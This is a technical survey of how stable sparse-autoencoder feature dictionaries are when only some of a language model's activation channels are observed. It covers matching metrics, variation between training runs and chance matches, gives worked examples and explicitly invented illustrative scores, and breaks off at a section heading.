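# Stability of learned feature dictionaries under partial observation of neural activations

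## Feature dictionaries and partial views of a network

A feature dictionary is a set of directions that an algorithm learns from the internal activity of a neural network, in the hope that each direction stands for one thing the network represents, such as a language, a topic or a grammatical role. Researchers use these dictionaries to describe what language models compute, to steer them, and to build monitors, which read a model's internal activity to detect some property of its input or behaviour. Nguyen, Soni and Hegde (2018) point out in *On Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries from Incomplete Samples* that most algorithms for learning a dictionary assume complete data. An observer may have only one layer out of dozens, some of the coordinates in that layer, or a compressed summary of them. Stability under partial observation concerns which directions reappear when the dictionary is learned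 from such partial data, which vanish or merge, and what a monitor can still detect.

### Activations, superposition and the linear model

Most current language models are transformers, networks that handle text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass each token through a stack of layers. The vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one token is an activation, and each coordinate of the vector is a channel. Much dictionary learning takes place on the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step at layer ℓ as

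h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + attention output + MLP output,

where attention moves information between tokens and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector on its own. The stream at any layer is therefore the input embedding plus everything that the layers so far have written.

The effect of losing channels depends on which vector they belong to. Inside an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each channel separately, so a single channel can have its own meaning. In the residual stream, as Barez and colleagues explain, no operation singles out individual channels, and a feature can lie along any direction. Losing a residual-stream channel should therefore remove a small part of many features, and seldom exactly one whole feature.

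Features can also outnumber channels. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports experiments in which small networks had to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were often active, the networks gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse (rarely active), the networks represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. This arrangement, called superposition, causes interference, because a reading along one feature's direction also picks up part of any active feature whose direction overlaps with it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use the term only where the directions overlap and a single decoder recovers every feature's value to a stated tolerance. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models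 is still a hypothesis, since channels that respond to several unrelated concepts can arise without it.

The model behind nearly all dictionary learning is linear:

x = Dz + ε.

Here x is an activation with m channels. D is the dictionary, an m × n matrix whose columns d₁, …, dₙ are the atoms, each of length one. The code z holds one number per atom, most of them zero on any given input, and ε is the part of x that the atoms don't explain. When there are more atoms than channels, some atoms must overlap. The usual measure of overlap is the dictionary's coherence, which *Dictionary Learning from Incomplete Data* (2017) defines as the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. Shi and colleagues give the classical lower bound on coherence, √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))). For 32,768 atoms, the bound is about 0.015 with 4,096 channels and about 0.021 with half as many. An actual dictionary's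 coherence can be far higher.

### The sparse autoencoder

Older methods of dictionary learning solve a separate optimisation problem to find z for every x, which is too slow for the volumes of data that language models produce. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that predicts the code in one step and rebuilds the activation from it. In the form that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give, the encoder and decoder are

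z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec,

and the columns of W_dec are the atoms. In early SAEs σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the absolute values in the code. This second term is the L1 penalty. A direct count of the active atoms would express the aim better, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so it gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Trainers also hold the atoms at unit length. Otherwise the network could shrink every code and lengthen every atom to compensate, and so lower the penalty with no gain in sparsity.

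The one-atom case shows the effect of the L1 penalty. Let x = a·d with a > 0, so that the atom d is present with strength a. The loss is then (a − z)² + λz, which is minimized at z = a − λ/2 if a > λ/2 and at z = 0 otherwise. The penalty therefore makes every strength too low, an effect known as shrinkage, and sets weak features to zero. With many atoms, features also compete. According to *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), the limit on total activation means that a feature keeps its magnitude only to the extent that it helps reconstruction.

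Instead of using a penalty, TopK sparsity keeps the k largest entries of the encoder's output and sets the others to zero. Barez and colleagues report common values of k from 32 to 150. The kept entries are not shrunk, but a feature drops out of the code whenever k others score higher on the same input. Under both methods, whether a feature appears in the code depends on its strength, which is compared with a threshold under the penalty and with other features under TopK. Missing channels weaken some features more than others, so they can change which features appear under either method.

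Even a full-view dictionary, learned from every channel, depends on the chosen sparsity setting. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early study of SAEs on language models, found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no kink to mark a preferred setting. The paper cautiously treats this as some evidence that there is no single correct decomposition. A full-view dictionary is therefore a reference for comparison, not the ground truth.

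### What a partial view leaves

Let O be the set of channels that an observer has, and S the matrix that selects them, with one row per observed channel and a single 1 in each row. Multiplying the linear model by S gives

Sx = SDz + Sε.

The code is the same z as before. What has changed is the dictionary that connects it to the data, since every atom has lost its unobserved coordinates. The length that remains to a unit atom is its retained norm. Take a network with three channels and four atoms, and delete the third channel:

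| Atom | Full view | Third channel deleted | Retained norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| d₂ | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.8) | 0.8 |
| d₃ | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | (0, 0.8) | 0.8 |
| d₄ | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

If only one atom is active at a time, each produces a distinct observation in the full view. In the partial view, ignoring error, the observer sees only two numbers, z₁ and 0.8(z₂ + z₃). The observer can still recover z₁, but the fourth atom has no effect on either number. The second and third atoms can no longer be told apart, although they are far from parallel in the full view, with a cosine of 0.28.

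### Four kinds of partial view

In the example, the same channel is missing from every sample, so S is one fixed matrix and more data from the same view give no direct evidence about the missing rows of D. The obvious reason to use such a view is to save storage. *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reports that a token takes 2 bytes as text and 8 kilobytes as an activation, 4,096 times as much. *Gemma Scope* (2024) estimates that activations for 8 billion tokens, from a single site and layer of Gemma 2 9B, take about 100 tebibytes. Keeping a quarter of the channels would cut the storage for activations to a quarter, but engineers have found ways to save storage without dropping channels. The Llama Scope team generates activations as training needs them instead of saving them in advance, and *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) describes replaying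 a smaller buffer of samples, which cuts storage by a factor of 8 to 64.

Latency is a weaker reason to record only some of a layer's channels. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) measured the delay from capturing one layer's activations in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, in a test-bed for tool-using agents. The capture added no measurable delay when the model handled one input at a time, and 0.067% when it handled eight. These figures exclude the time a monitor needs to process the data, which recording fewer channels might still reduce.

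Channels may instead go missing at random, with a different set missing from each sample and a mask recording which ones are present. Nguyen and colleagues name hyperspectral imaging and blood-glucose monitoring as applications. *Dictionary Learning from Incomplete Data* adapts the binary erasure channel, a model from communication theory in which each entry either arrives intact or disappears. A language-model counterpart would be a log that keeps a random quarter of the channels for each token. Apart from the space needed for the mask, this would save roughly as much storage as keeping a fixed quarter, but over many tokens every pair of channels would appear together. Unlike data from a fixed subset, the pooled data would therefore provide evidence about all of D.

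When monitors observe only part of a language model, they probably most often miss whole layers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations, that detect requests for help with cyber-attacks. These probes read one fixed layer from the middle of the model. The model computes those activations anyway, so the probe is the only added computation. Covering more layers with a dictionary takes a lot of computation. McDougall and colleagues trained crosscoders, SAEs with a single code for several layers, on just four layers of each model, and they note that the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers.

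Someone else may also choose which activations the observer sees. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes full "white-box" access from "grey-box" access, in which a developer gives outside evaluators limited access to internals, including hidden activations. A developer could provide grey-box access by sharing activations from a few layers or from some channels of one layer. This is mostly hypothetical for now, because *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that evaluators rarely, if ever, receive model internals.

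In a compressed projection, the observer sees Px, where P is a matrix with fewer rows than columns and each row mixes many channels, so no particular channel is missing. The model becomes Px = PDz + Pε. *Probing neural audio codecs for distinctions among English nuclear tunes* (2026) uses such a projection before training classifiers on representations of up to 512 dimensions. It keeps only the leading principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, to reduce the number of parameters and the risk of overfitting. An atom vanishes if it lies entirely in the discarded directions. Features that are seldom active add little variance, so principal components will probably preserve them poorly.

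### Two settings that are easily confused

Someone may train a dictionary on the full view and later apply it to incomplete input. The atoms are then fixed, so any failure is in inferring the code. In the three-channel example, suppose the encoder picks the atom with the largest inner product with the input. For the complete input d₂, the four scores are 0, 1, 0.28 and 0.6, so the encoder picks the right atom. When the missing channel is replaced with zero, the scores become 0, 0.64, 0.64 and 0, and d₂ and d₃ tie.

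A better procedure would discard the encoder and search for the sparsest code that fits Sx under the known matrix SD. Shi and colleagues cite a result from compressed sensing that, with a suitable matrix, on the order of k·log(n/k) measurements are enough to recover k active features out of n. Here SD must be suitable, and a suitable D does not guarantee that. In the example, two columns of SD are identical, so no procedure can distinguish their features from Sx alone.

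Alternatively, the dictionary may be learned from the partial view alone. The learner then has only the pairs (z₁, 0.8(z₂ + z₃)), and two atoms, (1, 0) and (0, 1), reconstruct them perfectly, so the reconstruction error gives no evidence that there are four features. The directions, their number and their codes can all change, and a full-view feature survives only if it matches an atom in the new dictionary under some stated rule.

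Results do not carry over from one setting to the other. An encoder given zeros in place of the unobserved channels may fail because such inputs are unlike its training data, even when the observed channels hold all the information a retrained SAE would need. Conversely, a learner limited to the partial view may never find an atom that an observer who already knew D could easily detect.

### Four things that can be stable

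When people ask whether a feature survives, most mean whether its atom keeps the same direction. A dictionary learned from O has no coordinates outside O, so a fair comparison truncates the full-view atoms to O and rescales them to unit length. Two training runs on identical full data can yield different atoms, so any claim that partial observation loses a feature has to account for this variation between runs.

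An atom's code records which inputs activate it and how strongly. The code can fail even when the atom's direction is unchanged, as the tie between d₂ and d₃ shows. It can also fail when every channel is present. Barez and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which an atom for "starts with S" does not activate on the word "short", though a probe for the first letter still does, because a more specific atom for that word has absorbed part of the first atom's direction.

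Sometimes only the subspace spanned by a group of atoms is stable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that if two features always occur together, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If their strengths vary independently, their joint contribution fills part of a plane. The data can determine that plane even when several pairs of atoms within it reconstruct the samples equally well. More generally, good reconstruction is weak evidence that the atoms match the true features. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) show that, in an idealised model with very sparse features, some solutions reach zero reconstruction loss without recovering any true features.

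Detecting a concept requires less than any of these, because it needs only some function of the observed channels that tracks the concept. In the three-channel example, an observer can detect that d₂ or d₃ is active without being able to tell which, and this is enough for a monitor that treats the two alike. The choice of function matters. Shi and colleagues work through the case of two independent features, each present with probability p, that share one channel with opposite signs, so that the channel holds f₁ − f₂. The best linear readout explains half the variance of each feature, however rare they are. A readout that takes the positive part for one feature and the negative part for the other explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, or about 95% when p is 0.05. An observer using a linear probe would wrongly conclude that much of the information was gone.

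## Measuring survival against ordinary variation between training runs

Two SAEs trained on the same activations usually learn different dictionaries if their weights start from different random values. The training loss has many local minima, and the starting weights affect which one gradient descent reaches. A loss of features counts as an effect of missing channels only if it exceeds this ordinary variation between runs, and measuring that variation requires a rule for when two atoms count as the same feature.

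### Comparing directions

The most common rule counts an atom of dictionary A as matched if its largest cosine with any atom of dictionary B reaches a threshold. Several studies use 0.7, which is an angle of about 46 degrees.

This nearest-neighbour rule can match several atoms of A to the same atom of B. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total cosine. Suppose a₁ has cosines of 0.9 with b₁ and 0.8 with b₂, while a₂ has cosines of 0.85 with b₁ and 0.2 with b₂. The nearest-neighbour rule matches both atoms to b₁, but the Hungarian algorithm pairs a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, because 0.8 + 0.85 is more than 0.9 + 0.2.

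To compare whole dictionaries, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, propose the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries of n unit-length atoms it is

PW-MCC(A, B) = (1/n) · max over π of Σᵢ |⟨aᵢ, b_π(i)⟩|,

where π ranges over the one-to-one pairings. Despite its name, this is an average absolute cosine between atoms, and activations do not enter into it. The absolute value treats an atom and its opposite as the same feature, which is generous to ordinary SAEs: their codes are never negative, so d and −d stand for different things. An average also hides the spread. A PW-MCC of 0.8 could mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.8, or that four-fifths of the pairs are identical and the rest are orthogonal. With a threshold of 0.7, all the atoms survive in the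 first case and 80% in the second.

On complete data, nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching give nearly the same result. When Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, replaced nearest neighbours with Hungarian matching, which is one-to-one, the two sets of matched features overlapped by 97.8%. Under a partial view, the results can differ more. In the three-channel example, d₂ and d₃ merge into one partial-view atom, so nearest-neighbour matching counts both as survivors and one-to-one matching counts only one. A large gap between the two counts is therefore a sign that features have merged.

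### Comparing codes on the same inputs

Cosines between atoms require a common set of channels. Codes don't, because the two SAEs can process the same tokens, each from the channels it has. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define the activation similarity of atom i in one SAE and atom j in another as

ρ(i, j) = E[zᵢ z′ⱼ] / √(E[zᵢ²] · E[z′ⱼ²]),

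where E is the average over inputs. This is the cosine between two long lists of activations, and it lies between 0 and 1 when codes are non-negative. An ordinary correlation would first subtract each atom's mean, which makes little difference for atoms that are rarely active.

Atoms with similar decoder directions do not necessarily have similar activations. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two SAEs can both reconstruct their inputs exactly and yet contain a pair of atoms with a decoder cosine of 1 and an activation similarity of 0, or a decoder cosine of 0 and an activation similarity of 1. The first case can arise when the two atoms are active on different inputs.

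Activation similarity also shows how a merger affects each feature. An atom's energy is defined here as the mean of its squared activation. If d₂ and d₃ are never active together and have equal energy, each has an activation similarity of √0.5, or about 0.71, with the merged atom. If d₂ supplies 90% of the merged atom's energy, the similarities are √0.9 ≈ 0.95 for d₂ and √0.1 ≈ 0.32 for d₃. The common feature, d₂, would then seem to have survived and the rare one, d₃, to have vanished, although both were merged into the same atom.

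One-to-one pairing cannot represent such cases, so Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport. Each atom gets a weight proportional to its energy. A transport plan then moves all the weight of one dictionary onto the other at the lowest total cost, where moving a unit of weight from atom i to atom j costs 2(1 − ρ(i, j)). An added entropy penalty makes the plan unique. An atom may send parts of its weight to several counterparts, and the total cost is exactly the sum of the atoms' contributions. However, rare features have little energy, so many of them could disappear without raising the total much. The separate contributions are therefore more useful than the total for studying rare features.

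Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much codes differ between training runs. They trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 atoms and k = 40 on layer 12 of the small language model Pythia-160M, and paired the atoms of different runs with the Hungarian algorithm. The matched atoms had an average cosine of 0.813. For each input, they then compared the sets of active atoms by intersection over union, the number of atoms active in both codes divided by the number active in either. The average was only 0.398, or about 23 shared atoms out of 40. The simple SAE encoder is not the only cause, since the overlap was slightly lower still, at 0.350, when they computed codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, an older method that adds one atom at a time to the reconstruction. They also prove that, for some dictionaries, even identical atoms allow different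 codes that reconstruct the input equally well. A monitor that reads particular entries of the code could therefore behave differently after retraining, even if the dictionary looks much the same.

A stricter test removes each atom's contribution from the activation and compares the effects on the network's output. If the output depends linearly on the activation, Suvorikova and colleagues show that the similarity of these effects equals ρ(i, j) times the cosine between the two atoms after the network has transformed them. Two atoms that are active on different inputs then cannot have similar effects, however close their directions. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting both how many matched pairs pass an output test and how many reach a high decoder cosine. The output test matters most for people who edit activations, while the codes are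 more relevant for a monitor, which only reads activations.

### Comparing subspaces

Procrustes analysis, which Sankaran (2021), in *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features*, applies to learned features, can test whether a group of atoms spans the same subspace in every run. Let X and Y be two tables with the same rows and p columns. The rows could be tokens and the columns the codes of p atoms, or the rows could be channels and the columns the atoms themselves. Procrustes analysis finds the orthogonal matrix R (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that minimises

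‖X − YR‖²,

the sum of squared differences after alignment. If YᵀX has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, the solution is R = UVᵀ. For more than two runs, Sankaran rotates every table towards a common average and updates the rotations and the average in turn.

Suppose one run learns the atoms (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns ⅓(2, 2, −1), ⅓(−1, 2, 2) and ⅓(2, −1, 2). No cosine between an atom from one run and an atom from the other exceeds 0.67, so no atom survives at a threshold of 0.7. The Procrustes error is still zero, because the second set is a rotation of the first.

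When a dictionary has many more atoms than channels, its atoms span the whole space, and a suitable rotation can nearly align even two random dictionaries. Procrustes analysis of atoms is therefore informative only for groups with fewer atoms than observed channels, so observing fewer channels reduces the maximum size of the groups it can test.

### How much dictionaries vary when nothing is missing

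In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They matched the SAEs' encoder vectors and decoder atoms separately, and called a feature shared only if both matchings gave it the same counterpart, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. By this rule, two SAEs on an MLP of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

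Comparing more runs increased the share of matched features only slowly. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an average SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, but the closest feature in the other run was unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. A convincing description of a feature is therefore poor evidence that the feature would appear in another run.

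Later studies on complete activation vectors report higher agreement:

| Study | Data | Atoms | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP | 32,768 | share with a match in encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | about 131,000 | same | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream | 16,384 | PW-MCC | about 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | average rate of reappearance in another run | about 0.75 |

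These results conflict less than they seem to. An average cosine will usually exceed the share of atoms that pass a strict double test. Paulo and Belrose also used larger dictionaries, and they found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow. Song and colleagues tried several settings for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC, so their 0.80 is closer to the best score a TopK SAE can reach than to what an arbitrary one would get. But measurement probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since 83% of their matched pairs had cosines above 0.58.

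The similarity of matched features depends strongly on how often they are active, which the overall average does not show. Matched features that were active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent features. Rare features often fail to reappear in another training run even with complete data, so it takes more runs to show that missing channels make them less stable.

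Song and colleagues also trained SAEs on synthetic data with a known dictionary. TopK SAEs scored 0.97 on recovery, which measures how well the learned atoms match the true ones, and agreement between runs converged to a similar value. The two scores differed when there were 160 atoms for 80 true features. Recovery was 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77, because several learned atoms could serve equally well for the same feature. With 80 atoms for 800 features, both scores fell, to 0.75 and 0.60. An SAE trained on a partial view might go from having too few atoms to having more than it needs, since a feature whose observed coordinates are all near zero no longer competes for an atom.

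The largest of these experiments is by Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature of one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained an atom whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable. Training for longer, up to 10 billion tokens, reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%. On a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, so the agreement depends on something GPT-2 learned.

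The unstable features carried little of the signal. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four unstable features for every stable one. Deleting the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions than deleting the stable ones. This is reassuring for describing most of what a network does, but less so for monitoring rare events, because a feature that is essential for detecting such an event can contribute almost nothing to average error.

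Individual unstable atoms rarely reappeared, but the directions they jointly occupied did. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the leading singular directions of one run's unstable atoms explained the unstable atoms of other runs nearly as well as those runs' own leading directions did. They also ran a supporting test on synthetic data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every run, while those in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time because different runs divided the plane differently.

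The close match between the within-run and cross-run curves is better evidence of a shared subspace than the overlap by itself, because some transfer between runs would occur even if the subspace were random. The unstable atoms had an effective rank (a measure of how many dimensions they fill) of about 60% of the channels, and a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions captures 60% of a typical vector's squared length. Gerasimov and colleagues say that the result does not prove that every unstable feature arises in this way.

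The type of SAE also affects the baseline, but studies disagree about which type is more reproducible. Paulo and Belrose found SAEs with an L1 penalty more reproducible than TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same, with only 0.3% of features unstable under an L1 penalty at a similar level of sparsity, though the reconstruction was worse. Song and colleagues found the opposite. In their experiments, the standard SAEs had many rarely active features, which matched poorly and lowered the average. Different numbers of dead features (atoms that are never active) may also explain part of the disagreement. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, use "stability" to mean how distinguishable the atoms within a single dictionary are, so their score doesn't bear on this question.

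### Training for greater agreement

The effect of missing channels would be easier to see if training were more reproducible. Fel and colleagues (2025) proposed archetypal SAEs, which constrain each atom to be a weighted average of fixed reference points, typically the cluster centres that k-means finds in the data, and reported that this made dictionaries more stable. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) argue that the stability comes from the starting point rather than the constraint. Every run begins with the same cluster centres as its atoms, so the distance between two dictionaries is zero before training starts. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilisation, in which runs with different starting points converge.

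In one test on Pythia-160M, each run had its own random starting point. After 50 million tokens, the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) from an atom to its nearest neighbour in another run was about 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs and 0.35 for archetypal ones. When the runs shared a starting point, the distance between archetypal SAEs stayed at zero throughout.

Brzozowski and Chung also object that the cosine can make unrelated atoms near the mean look alike. Activations often have a large average vector, and cluster centres computed from them all point partly towards it. In Pythia, the average cosine between different centres was 0.36, and it fell to 0.002 when Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean. Fel and colleagues' paper describes a standardisation step that would prevent this problem, but Brzozowski and Chung report that the public code does not contain it.

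The argument about the starting point seems right regardless of the experimental results, since runs that begin with identical dictionaries cannot demonstrate convergence. The claim that the archetypal constraint gives no benefit of its own is weaker because it rests on a few settings. Brzozowski and Chung have also proposed their own method for stabilising SAEs.

If a partial-view SAE starts from a truncated copy of the full-view dictionary to save time, much of the resulting agreement between the two could come from the copying. Paulo and Belrose describe a similar problem with the Gemma Scope SAEs, which all started from the same random seed. They think earlier success in matching features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 probably depended on that shared seed.

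*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) constrains each feature's encoder vector to have an inner product of exactly one with its atom. In ordinary SAEs, this product is close to one for many features but near zero for a substantial fraction, and the features near zero reappear less often in other dictionaries. With the constraint, TopK SAEs with 65,000 atoms on Gemma 2 2B agreed more closely across seeds throughout training and had almost no dead features.

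Nelson and colleagues found that allowing negative codes raised the average cosine between matched atoms on Pythia from 0.813 to 0.873 and the overlap of active atoms from 0.398 to 0.631, but made reconstruction slightly worse. A more expressive encoder, which refines the code over several steps, made the codes almost perfectly reproducible on the simpler of their two synthetic datasets, with an overlap of 0.997. On Pythia its overlap was 0.375, lower than for the plain TopK SAE, so success on synthetic data is evidently a poor guide to results on real activations.

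Another approach, which takes more compute, is to train many SAEs and keep the features they share. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. These shared features would make a good reference for tests of survival, because we would expect them to reappear if the activations were fully observed. Their number may also grow with the size of the SAE. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* reports such growth in two embedding models. This is compatible with the falling percentages in Paulo and Belrose, since the number of shared features can rise more slowly than the size of the dictionary.

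### Three comparisons

All the seed studies above train on complete activation vectors. To measure the effect of missing channels, one would train several SAEs on the full view and several on the partial view, then compare them in pairs: full with full, partial with partial, and full with partial. Five runs of each kind give 10, 10 and 25 pairs, respectively.

Both comparisons that involve the full view should use truncated and rescaled atoms, Sd / ‖Sd‖. The full–full comparison needs this because truncation changes cosines even without retraining, as the merger of d₂ and d₃ shows. Truncation also makes cosines noisier when no atoms merge. If two atoms have a cosine of 0.7 and their coordinates behave like random draws, their cosine on 64 random channels will typically differ from 0.7 by about 0.06, which is enough to move many pairs across the threshold.

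If an atom has almost no retained norm, a study should list its feature as unobservable instead of counting its matches. Rescaling an atom with a retained norm of 0.02 to unit norm multiplies its observed coordinates by 50, and these may be little more than training noise.

The scores below are invented. Each is the average share of atoms in one dictionary that have a match in the other, at a threshold of 0.7.

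| Invented case | Full–full | Partial–partial | Full–partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

In case A, 39% of full-view features have no match in the partial view, but 36% have no match in a second full-view run. The missing channels therefore account for only about three percentage points of the 39%.

Cases B and C have similar full–partial scores but different explanations. In B, the partial-view dictionaries differ from each other as much as from the full-view one, so the observed channels do not seem to determine a single dictionary. Comparing subspaces could test whether the runs divide the same region in different ways. In C, the partial-view dictionaries match each other but differ from the full-view one. Widespread merging would cause this, and comparing codes could confirm it, since each merged atom would be active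 on inputs that activate any of several full-view features. Even complete agreement between partial-view runs could prove something about the true features only if the assumptions of a uniqueness theorem held.

Averages over all features can hide offsetting changes, so it also helps to calculate each feature's rate of reappearance, as Gerasimov and colleagues do, separately for the full and partial views. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one feature reappears in 19 of 20 further full-view runs but only 2 of 20 partial-view runs. The missing channels almost certainly caused that difference. If another feature reappears in 9 of 20 full-view runs and 7 of 20 partial-view runs, that is no evidence of an effect. With 20 runs, the standard error of a rate near one-half is about 0.11, which is too large to detect small changes in a single feature.

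Estimates of the uncertainty in the averages must also account for variation between training runs. The 25 full–partial pairs involve only ten SAEs, so one unusual SAE affects five pairs. Resampling whole runs allows for this, while treating the pairs as independent understates the uncertainty. Suvorikova and colleagues provide confidence intervals for their transport costs, but they hold the trained SAEs fixed, so the intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of evaluation documents.

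Everything else should stay the same between the views, including the tokens and their order, the training length, the type of SAE and the method of choosing starting weights. Whether to fix the number of atoms and k is less clear. Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising k from 32 to 80 increased the unstable share from 5% to 12%, so a change in k alone could look like an effect of missing channels. But the same number of atoms may be too many for a small view. The safest design repeats the comparison at several dictionary sizes, with full-view controls at each.

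### Matches that arise by chance

A smaller view also makes it easier for unrelated atoms to match. In a space with |O| dimensions, the cosine between two random unit vectors is approximately normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√|O|. The largest of m independent standard normal values is roughly √(2 ln m). The best cosine between a given atom and m random ones is therefore roughly

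√(2 ln m / |O|).

For m = 16,384, the formula gives 0.14 with 1,024 channels and 0.55 with 64. These values are somewhat high, and the formula fails altogether in very small views. The last column below gives the median best cosine calculated from the distribution of angles between random vectors.

| Observed channels | Rough formula | Median best cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 256 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
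| 64 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 32 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 16 | above 1 | 0.81 |

With 1,024 channels, a cosine of 0.7 is far above chance, but with about 24 channels, half of all random atoms would reach it. If an experiment kept the threshold at 0.7 while removing more and more channels, measured survival would eventually rise as chance matches became more common.

In the synthetic test by Song and colleagues, the score expected by chance is high because there are only 8 channels and 16 true features. The median best absolute cosine between a random atom and 16 others in 8 dimensions is about 0.68, though one-to-one matching would lower that somewhat. The TopK SAE's score of 0.97 is well above that, but the standard SAE's 0.63 is probably not much better than random.

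Chance matches between real atoms are probably more common than the formula suggests, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so their atoms occupy fewer effective dimensions than there are channels. Subtracting the mean activation before training removes one source of false matches. To account for the rest, it is better to estimate the chance level from data than from the formula. One could draw random vectors with the same covariance as the observed activations and count how many find a match in the partial-view dictionary. Another control is to train SAEs on the same channels of a network with random weights, as Gerasimov and colleagues did for the full view. The threshold for each view can then be the cosine that, say, 1% of the unrelated vectors exceed.

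This problem affects codes less, because their similarity depends on the number of tokens rather than the number of channels. Two unrelated atoms that are each active on 0.1% of a million tokens will both be active on about one token. If two atoms pass the cosine threshold in a small view but are active on different inputs, the match is probably accidental.

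## When the same channels are always missing

Deleting the same channel from every sample can make atoms merge or vanish, as the earlier three-channel example showed. The two atoms that merged in that example lost equal amounts of length. In the example below, the third channel is again deleted, but the two atoms lose different amounts.

| Atom | Full view | Third channel deleted | Retained norm | Outcome |
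|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | merges with a₂ |
| a₂ | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | merges with a₁ |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | vanishes |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | unchanged |

The observer now has two numbers for each input, z₁ + 0.6z₂ and z₄. The atoms a₁ and a₂ were 53° apart in the full view but now point the same way, and the merged atom is more likely to be mistaken for a₁ than for a₂. If the two features are never active together and have equal energy, the merged atom has an activation similarity of 0.86 with a₁ and 0.51 with a₂.

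The difference in length also matters to an observer who knows the truncated atoms in advance. A reading of 0.6 in the first channel fits either z₁ = 0.6 or z₂ = 1 equally well. The first code has the smaller sum, so an L1 penalty always selects it, and the observer attributes every activation of a₂ to a₁.

Anyone with the full-view dictionary can calculate such effects before training anything on the partial view. If two unit atoms have a cosine of c in the full view and retained norms r and r′, their cosine in the partial view is

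(c − c_miss) / (r r′),

where c_miss is the sum of the products of their coordinates over the deleted channels. For a₁ and a₂ this is (0.6 − 0)/(1 × 0.6) = 1. Deletion can also move atoms apart. The atoms (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0, 0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.64, all of it from the third channel, and without that channel they are orthogonal.

### Retained norm and the sparsity penalty

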